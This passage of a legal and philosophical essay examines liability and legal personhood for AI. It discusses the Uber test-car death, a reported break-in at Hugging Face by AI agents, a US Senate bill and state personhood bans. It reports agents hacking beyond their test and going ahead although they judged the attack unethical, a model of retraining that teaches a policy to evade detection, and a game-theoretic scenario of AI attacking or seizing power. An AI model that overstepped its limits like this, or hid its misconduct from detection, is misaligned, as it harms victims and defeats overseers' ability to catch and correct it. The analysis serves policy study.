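They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI would be a mistake, at least for now. It would require large changes to the law, might encourage people to think that AI systems should have rights too, and could draw attention away from the humans involved. They believe that smaller changes would bring most of the same benefits, such as new crimes for people who handle AI carelessly, or a rule that every system must have a named person who is responsible for it. This seems right. If the aim is to make OpenAI more careful, fining the company does that more directly than punishing a model, especially a research prototype that it never planned to sell and had already shut down.

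Punishment would also be odd for a system that its developer can retrain. Hallevy suggests counterparts to the usual sentences, with deletion in place of execution and a period out of service in place of prison. Deletion stops a system only if no copies remain. A period out of service protects people while it lasts, but the frozen policy returns unchanged. Retraining could change the policy, and looks more like rehabilitation than deletion or suspension does.

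It may not work as intended, though. Suppose an agent has an impossible task, so that an honest attempt earns 0. A break-in that the training procedure misses earns a reward of $g$, and one that it detects costs $c$. If the probability of detection is $p$, breaking in pays whenever

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,c$$

With $g = 1$ and $c = 9$, breaking in raises the policy's expected score if the procedure detects fewer than one break-in in ten. The economist Gary Becker used much the same reasoning about human criminals in 1968. Retraining can raise the policy's score by making it stop breaking in, or by making its break-ins harder to detect, which lowers $p$. Heavier penalties don't rule out the second result. So developers need good detection, and they can retrain a model whether or not a court has convicted it. A conviction would add only condemnation, and it is doubtful whether a machine is a fitting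 target for that.

### The Uber test car

Prosecutors have dealt with a death caused by a partly autonomous machine before, and they charged the person supervising it. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driven by software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber, whose software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

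In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. There was no trial, so the case settled very little about a developer's duties under criminal law.

Vasquez neglected her duty to watch the road, but Uber chose the software, the safety procedures and the task of watching a car that mostly drove itself, and only she was convicted. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" fits this outcome. The prosecution was possible because Arizona, like many states, punishes negligent killing, and because somebody was in the driver's seat. Neither condition was met in the Hugging Face intrusion. The closest equivalent to a driver would be whoever was on call on 27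 June and advised against stopping the test, but it would be unfair to single out that person for a decision about how to run an entire research programme.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill

Republican Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy want to change the hacking law so that cases like this have a defendant. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes a divided subcommittee. Hawley compared agents to any other dangerous product, most of his fellow Republicans worried about falling behind China, and the Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to attend. Ohm told the senators that hacking law could be of limited use because it requires proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He also recommended strict liability for developers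 and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, describes the two main tests in the senators' proposed AI Agent Accountability Act. An operator, which seems to mean whoever runs the agent, would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. Both could face criminal charges as well as civil claims, and state attorneys general could prosecute alongside the federal government. Murphy has said executives might go to jail.

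The test for developers would make the biggest difference. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would supply the crime that Hallevy's second model lacked. In a case like Hugging Face, a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, and the early warnings would matter a great deal to that question.

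The test for operators is harder to satisfy. A company that bought an agent for office work and had no idea that it might attack anyone would not be liable. A company that suspected the danger but wasn't sure would seem to escape liability too, unless courts read the knowledge requirement loosely. But Hawley described the bill in Roll Call as punishing "reckless deployment", which would cover the company with suspicions. The bill's final wording will have to settle this.

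The test for developers could send people to prison for ordinary carelessness, when criminal law usually requires a gross departure from proper care. It might also discourage useful safety tests, because a developer can't find out how dangerous a model is without letting it attempt dangerous things, sometimes with safeguards off. The best answer is that the bill requires only reasonable safeguards, which can include better containment during the test. But developers will want to know in advance what counts as reasonable, and a jury that hears about a break-in afterwards may find it hard to believe that the containment was good enough.

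Reports from early October differ on whether the bill had been introduced. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) describes it as introduced, while LaCasse wrote a day later that the senators had announced plans to introduce it. It had not become law by early December. Even if Congress passes it, prosecutors couldn't use it to punish anyone for what happened in July 2026, because the US Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct.

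## Whether an artificial agent could be a legal person

The Hawley-Murphy bill would give prosecutors a human or corporate defendant when an AI agent hacks into a computer. Some lawyers and philosophers have proposed making the agent a legal person instead, so that it could own money, make contracts or owe damages in its own name. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* refused to treat a chatbot this way, but its decision shows only that the law hasn't granted chatbots that status. Legislatures and courts have granted it to several things that can't think.

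### A bundle that comes apart

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of what makes something a legal person. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person, so almost anything could become one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of more specific abilities, such as owning property or owing damages. Existing legal systems hand out these abilities in very different combinations:

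| Entity | Can own property | Can sue | Can owe damages | Can vote | Who acts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult citizen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Herself |
| Newborn baby | Yes | Yes | No | No | A parent or guardian |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Directors and staff |
| Ship, in American maritime law | No | No | Yes | No | Owner and crew |
| Whanganui River, New Zealand | Yes | Yes | In principle | No | Two human guardians |

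The ship is the oddest of these. If it damages a pier and its owner is abroad and out of reach, the pier's owner can sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay her. Nobody thinks the ship did wrong or has any interest in the outcome.

Legal personhood can be granted on two different grounds, which *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) calls "natural" and "juristic" personhood. A natural person has rights because she is owed them, while a juristic person has rights because the arrangement is useful to other people. The paper traces the distinction to Pope Innocent IV, who wrote around 1250 that a monastery could hold rights as a fictional person, though rights of a different kind from a human's because it had no soul. A company is the modern example of a juristic person, since it is easier to sign a contract with one company than with its thousand shareholders.

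Whether it would be useful to make a machine a legal person is a separate question from whether the machine can suffer, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. Legal personhood might be useful even for a machine that feels nothing. If a machine does suffer, it might deserve protection without being able to sign a lease, just as cruelty laws protect dogs even though dogs can't own property.

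### An artificial trustee

The law professor Lawrence Solum made an early and careful case for usefulness in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds and manages property for another person's benefit. Suppose a woman leaves money in trust for her grandson. At first a program advises the human trustee. Later the program makes nearly all the decisions and the human just signs. Eventually somebody suggests doing without the human, who costs money and might steal from the fund.

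Solum considered two objections to a program serving as a trustee. The first is that a trustee who mismanages the money has to repay it, and a program has nothing to repay it with. Solum answered that the program could carry insurance. The second is that a program can't use judgement when something unexpected happens. If a grandmother's trust pays for her grandson to go to "university" and he wants to train as a pilot, someone has to decide what she would have wanted. Solum thought the trust could leave such decisions to a human.

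The objection about judgement has become much weaker since 1992, because a language model can discuss the grandmother's probable wishes as sensibly as many trustees. Reinforcement learning raises a different worry, that a program rewarded in training only for growing the fund might gamble with it, much as the delivery robot learned to cut across the cycle lane.

But it is not obvious why the program itself should be the trustee. Banks and trust companies already do this work, and one of them could run the same program, charge less than it does now and remain liable for the losses. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, a critique of AI personhood, Solum himself rejected the comparison between AI systems and companies, because it seemed to him that companies still need the rights and property of human beings.

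### Electronic persons and empty pockets

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar idea for robots. Its resolution listed several ways to pay for the harm they cause, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. In the long run, it suggested, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The argument runs roughly as follows:

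1. Learning robots will cause harm that victims can't trace to any particular person's carelessness.
2. Victims should receive compensation anyway.
3. A robot with its own insurance or fund could pay them.
4. To owe and pay damages, the robot needs a legal status of its own.

The last step of the argument is weak, because victims can be compensated without making the artificial agent a legal person. Most countries require drivers to carry insurance, which pays the people their cars injure, and no legislature has needed to make cars legal persons for this to work. A compensation fund can also pay victims directly.

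Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for artificial agents would be harmful as well as unnecessary. People could use robots as liability shields, leaving a victim to sue a machine that owns very little and collect almost nothing even if she won. They point to the International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise tin prices. It collapsed in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the debts belonged to the Council, which was a separate legal person, and that creditors couldn't make the member governments pay.

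The delivery robot shows how the shield would work. Suppose each robot becomes an electronic person with a fund of €2,000, which is all that anyone can claim when it hurts somebody. The cyclist with a €10,000 injury is €8,000 short. The company's incentives change too. On the earlier figures, the short way earns €12 an hour and the long way €10, and the short way injures someone 0.0006 times an hour on average. If the fund holds $K$ euros and the company refills it after every accident, the short way remains more profitable whenever

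$$12 - 0.0006K > 10, \quad \text{that is, whenever } K < 3{,}333$$

With €2,000 in each fund, the company makes €10.80 an hour by the short way and keeps using it. A fund of €4,000 would make it switch, but anyone the robot still injured badly could be €6,000 short of full compensation.

Defenders of electronic persons can correctly reply that limited companies raise the same problem, because the courier company could already put each robot into a separate subsidiary with €2,000 in the bank. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) treats this as a reason for alarm, since rich people have long used corporate personhood to gain privileges and avoid responsibility for their actions. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024) also think robot rights are best compared with corporate rights rather than human rights.

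The law has remedies for abuse of companies. Courts occasionally make owners pay a company's debts, directors can be personally liable for their own wrongs, and regulators require banks and insurers to hold minimum capital. A legislature could apply similar rules to electronic persons. But each remedy either holds a human liable or makes a human put up more money. The comparison with companies therefore answers the objection that electronic persons would be uniquely dangerous, but leaves it unclear what they would add.

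### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a more ambitious argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They are concerned with future systems that have goals of their own and are powerful enough to be dangerous. They propose giving these systems a few basic rights in private law: to own property, to make contracts and to sue people who wrong them. The purpose is to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the systems are conscious. It has four main premises:

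1. Developers may build capable systems whose goals conflict with human ones.
2. Under current law, humans can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, and it can't rely on any promise they make to it. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first.
3. Repeated trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.
4. Neither side can trade safely without property, contracts and courts to enforce them.

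A small game shows how this works. In the table, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side keeps the peace (5 instead of 3) or attacks (1 instead of 0). So both attack and get 1, though both would have preferred 3. Now suppose that peace also allows trade worth 0.5 a year to each side, and that each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The trade is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ in total, so lasting peace is worth 8. A side that expects peace no longer gains by attacking, but one that expects an attack still does, so trade makes peace stable without guaranteeing it.

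The argument is weakest for the most dangerous systems. If a system could gain 50 by seizing everything, trade would have to be worth more than 4.7 a year to deter it, and humans may have little to sell to a system that powerful. The rights would also let it build up wealth in the meantime, which could make an attack easier. Salib and Goldstein recognise that their proposal works only while humans have something to offer.

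The argument also requires a system with fairly stable goals that responds to promises. A Q-learning table doesn't qualify, and neither does the CoinRun player, which can't read a contract. The comparison with companies supports Salib and Goldstein's argument, since companies with conflicting aims mostly sue each other instead of using violence. But police and courts can still overpower a company, and they might not be able to overpower the systems the argument concerns.

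### Duties without rights

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and colleagues, recommends giving up the search for the property that makes something a person. The paper describes personhood as a bundle of obligations, covering both rights and responsibilities, that a community confers. It focuses on which obligations would be useful to assign to a particular AI system in a particular context, and how people could identify the system that has them. A community could confer some parts of the bundle without the others, although they occur together in human beings.

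Suppose an agent keeps buying and selling things on rented servers after its owner dies. A legislature could sensibly let creditors sue the agent and seize its account, as they might seize a ship, without giving it free speech or a right to keep running. This fits a pragmatic view, on which the law grants personhood where it is useful. One problem with this view is that personhood may be useful to some people at the expense of others. Courier companies would benefit greatly if people harmed by their agents had to sue electronic persons with small funds instead of the companies. The pragmatic view also has trouble with the possibility that an AI system is owed something whether or not this suits anyone, because it treats calling the system a person as a political claim, not a description of its nature.

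Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues take a middle position in *Law-Following AI* (2025), arguing that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that carry out illegal orders without the fear or conscience that might stop a human employee. An agent under a legal duty not to hack, defraud or spy should refuse such orders, and developers would have to train it to do so.

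Imposing legal duties on an artificial agent would serve a purpose even though the agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, because the duties would take effect through humans. They would give regulators a standard for deciding which agents are safe to deploy, and they would let a court find an agent's conduct unlawful. Such a finding would supply the wrongdoer missing from the vicarious liability claim over the delivery robot. If the agents that entered Hugging Face had owed such duties, a legislature could have made OpenAI answer for the breach of duty without requiring proof of what its staff intended.

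Giving an artificial agent legal duties without rights would not let its owner use it as a liability shield, since nobody has a reason to sue an agent with no property in place of its owner. It would also avoid giving wealth to dangerous systems. But the proposal has an ugly precedent in the American slave states, which punished enslaved people for crimes while denying them nearly every right. Duties without rights are acceptable for an agent only if it isn't owed those rights, and the usefulness of the arrangement can't settle whether it is.

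### Loss of control and machine corporations

Hoel and Aguirre oppose personhood on both grounds. On the natural ground, they argue that human-like rights require a consciousness that is unified, lasts over time, and includes experiences that feel good or bad. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious. Even if a frontier system were conscious, they argue, its consciousness wouldn't belong to one enduring subject, especially now that such systems often work as swarms.

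This is a high but reasonable standard for granting rights like a person's. It is less convincing as a reason to deny all protection. A system that had only brief, disconnected episodes of pain might be no one in particular, but there would still be a reason not to cause that pain. Hoel and Aguirre recommend avoiding the problem by building systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

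On the juristic ground, they argue that giving rights to an AI system means losing some control over it, because rights protect their holder from other people's control. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that AI systems can argue for more rights themselves, while companies can do so only through people. Some rights would also be absurd for AI systems because they can be copied. If AI systems could vote, whoever made the most copies would win the election.

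The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes "thin" personhood, mainly the ability to own property, make contracts and go to court, from the "thick" personhood of citizens. Someone can support thin personhood for AI systems and reject the thick kind. The right to vote is a poor example of what most supporters want. Companies are legal persons but don't vote, and one good reason is that they can multiply as easily as AI systems can, since one person can register a hundred companies in an afternoon.

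Hoel and Aguirre would answer that thin rights tend to grow. The history of American companies supports this view, since they began with limited powers and now have constitutional rights to speak and to spend money on elections. There are also signs of growth that don't depend on any AI system asking for it. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes companies that defend their chatbots with free-speech arguments. Elon Musk's xAI told a federal court that the outputs of its model Grok are protected speech. After Grok produced output praising Hitler, the apology appeared under Grok's own name.

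Hoel and Aguirre think the most pressing danger is the machine corporation, a company that an AI system runs without any humans. They say that Delaware, where many American companies register, is exploring a type of company with a single member and an AI agent in full charge. The agent wouldn't be a legal person, but the company would be, and the agent could use all the company's rights. Some lawyers think a person can already do something similar under existing law by setting up a company, writing rules that put a program in control, and then leaving. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*, thinks governments are unlikely to prevent this because they would have to change company law in many jurisdictions.

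The reply that companies raise the same problems fails here, because it relies on the people inside companies. As the Future of Life Institute notes elsewhere, humans always control a company, even if it is a separate person in law. A court can question a director, disqualify her or send her to prison. A machine corporation keeps limited liability but removes the people whom courts usually hold responsible when something goes wrong. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that a natural person control every AI system and that courts be able to read a record of its decisions, which would restore some of this accountability.

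### Which copy is the person

A company has one entry in a register and a human has one body, but "an AI system" can mean a file of weights, a running copy of that file, or a copy together with its memory and tools. Anyone who wanted to make "the agent" behind the Hugging Face break-in pay compensation would have to decide whether one agent owed the money or hundreds did.

For debts, a legislature can choose which unit counts as the legal person. A ship keeps its legal identity when its owner replaces the crew and the engine, because people identify it by its entry in a register. The European Parliament wanted a register for robots, and Hoel and Aguirre recommend one for AI systems. But the choice of unit affects how much a creditor can collect. If the courier company registers 50 robots separately, each with €2,000, the cyclist can collect at most €2,000, but if it registers the fleet as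 one entity with the same total, she can collect up to €100,000.

If the robots keep learning, it is harder to justify the choice between one legal person and many by looking at the robots themselves. Fifty robots running the same frozen policy behave alike and share its faults, so treating them as a single entity makes sense. If they continue to learn, they start out identical but come to behave differently as each adapts to its own streets. After a month, only some of them may cut across cycle lanes. A sensible register would record which policy each robot runs and when it changed, but still keep one fund for the fleet.

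A register doesn't help if a system's rights depend on what it is owed. We would owe two babies just as much if they were registered as one. If each running copy of a system has interests, a person could create a thousand claims by starting a thousand copies, and stopping them at the end of a task may be a serious matter. If only the weights have interests, stopping a run harms nobody. A court couldn't determine which is true by looking at a register.

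### Whether reinforcement learners are owed anything

If legal personhood is granted because it is useful, how a system learned hardly matters. Some rivers are legal persons though they learn nothing, and an insured robot could pay damages whether engineers trained it by reinforcement or wrote its rules by hand. Reinforcement learning does affect whether making the system pay would change its behaviour. A fine doesn't alter the policy of a robot that has stopped learning. If the robot is still learning, the fine will affect what it learns only if its developer makes money part of the reward. A language model that reads about the fine might take it into account, but if a fine works only through the developer's reward function, a court might as well fine the developer.

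The other ground is where RL could matter more. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that even the simple RL programs of that time had a very small but nonzero moral importance:

1. Sentience, the capacity for conscious experience, comes in degrees that depend on how many relevant operations a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. RL programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains.
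3. These operations are relevant to how well an animal's life goes.
4. So RL programs deserve a very small amount of moral consideration.

The second premise has good support. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's dopamine system behaves much like the error term in Q-learning's update rule. Tomasik defends the first premise partly with an argument from evolution. If sentience had appeared all at once, two completely unconscious parents would have had a fully conscious child, which seems unlikely because a child's brain is so similar to its parents'.

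But something can come in degrees and still be absent, as wealth is for many people. The gradual change from unconscious ancestors to conscious animals shows that there were faint cases of consciousness in between, but not that a table of three numbers is one of them. Tomasik also says that people who believe consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to RL programs having experiences. This more cautious argument is harder to reject.

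The third premise also has a problem. Suppose a program chooses once between two levers that give rewards of 1 and 10. If 10 is subtracted from both, the rewards become −9 and 0, and the program will still learn to prefer the same lever. If reward were pleasure and negative reward were pain, the first version of the program would feel pleasure whichever lever it chose, while the second would feel either pain or nothing, even though both end up doing the same thing. One of Tomasik's imaginary robots avoids this by comparing each reward with the average of its past rewards, so that only an unusually low reward would count as pain. There is no reason for most RL systems to work exactly this way.

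Programs with very little moral weight could still matter if there were many of them. If one program had a millionth of a person's moral importance, ten million running copies would together count as much as ten people. Tomasik doesn't conclude that anyone should give these programs legal rights, and he thinks present duties to animals are far more urgent.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, look at more capable systems. They ask whether an AI system could soon be a "moral patient", something that matters for its own sake, and they describe two routes. One is through consciousness. The other is through "robust agency", which means more than learning and pursuing goals. They set aside very simple RL agents, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses, and distinguish three levels above them:

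- An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions.
- A reflective agent can also endorse or reject its own beliefs and desires.
- A rational agent can also judge whether they are justified and adopt principles to act on.

The case for counting intentional agents is that a life may go better when desires come true, whether or not anyone feels it. Many people think it wrongs a dead woman to break a promise about her funeral, though she will never know. If that is right, a system with real desires could have interests without having experiences. Long and colleagues say this argument is more controversial than the one based on consciousness, and they claim only that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough.

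They treat RL as a natural starting point for building such agents because it is the branch of AI most directly concerned with agents that pursue goals. They cite programs that learn a model of a game and plan with it, and others that break a long task into subgoals. They also expected combining RL with language models to produce more examples, and it since has. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was unethical, which looks like judging one's conduct by a principle, though they went ahead anyway.

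An RL system can be an agent in Butlin's minimal sense and still be far from having any moral claim on people. Butlin, who co-wrote the welfare paper, accepts that some language agents act while doubting that they have genuine desires. Long and colleagues want AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, but they don't ask for legal rights. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel advises against building systems whose moral status is open to dispute. In *Debatable AI Persons* (2026), he points out that such systems would force people to choose between risking human lives for something that may have no interests and wronging something that may have them.

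### Bans in the United States and retreat in Europe

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first ban in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects, but preserves it for companies and towns. Liebman reports that the bill's original sponsor warned of orangutans with rights, a tree that owns itself and brothels staffed by robots. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that excludes eleven categories, including AI, weather, plants and astronomical objects.

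| State | Position by early December 2026 | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | Bars granting personhood |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | Defines "person" for reading statutes |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Bars granting or recognising personhood |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Excludes AI from "person" in the state code |
| Ohio | Bill | Would bar personhood, property, company office and liability |
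| Kentucky | Proposal from September 2026 | Would deny personhood and its use as a criminal defence |

North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill before passing it and left only a general definition, Liebman explains, though people often count the state among those with bans. Tennessee's law also relies on a definition (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*, 2025). Its sponsors cited robots as chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Eger's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that most of the state's AI bills had stalled.

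The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, the most detailed of the bills, would bar an AI system from owning anything or serving as a company's director or manager, which would rule out the plainest form of machine corporation. It would make "any direct or indirect harm" the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the system, and make developers liable for defects. The courier company would therefore be responsible for the cyclist's injury, whereas the federal AI LEAD Act would probably let it be dismissed from the case. The Ohio bill would also let victims pursue a parent company that deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying, which is the corporate version of Bryson and colleagues' liability shield. The bill was still in a House committee in spring 2026.

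The Kentucky proposal, from Representative Adrielle Camuel, is narrower. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, says it would confirm that people can't use AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. That would help in a case against someone who uses an agent to commit a crime, but not in a case like Hugging Face, where no human seems to have intended the crime.

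Ohio's bill not only refuses AI systems a legal status but also declares that they are not sentient and may not be "considered to possess consciousness". A legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't make a system unconscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that such declarations are unwise for this reason, and that a ban on personhood does little for accountability, since courts can already hold several parties responsible. Any later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in saying that they close the question permanently, but the expiry date it suggests would at least force a new vote. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June.

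The bans would also affect the proposals for limited status. Utah defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or other person. A court would have to decide whether an AI agent with duties but no rights falls under that definition. Neither Utah's ban nor Idaho's mentions an ordinary company with an AI system in charge.

The European Union later moved away from its own suggestion, though it didn't ban legal personality for AI systems. In 2018, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against making robots electronic persons, arguing that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. An expert group advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that legal personality wasn't needed for liability purposes. In October 2020 the Parliament said that giving AI systems legal personality was unnecessary, because the harm they cause nearly always results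 from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It still proposed requiring the operators of high-risk systems to buy insurance.
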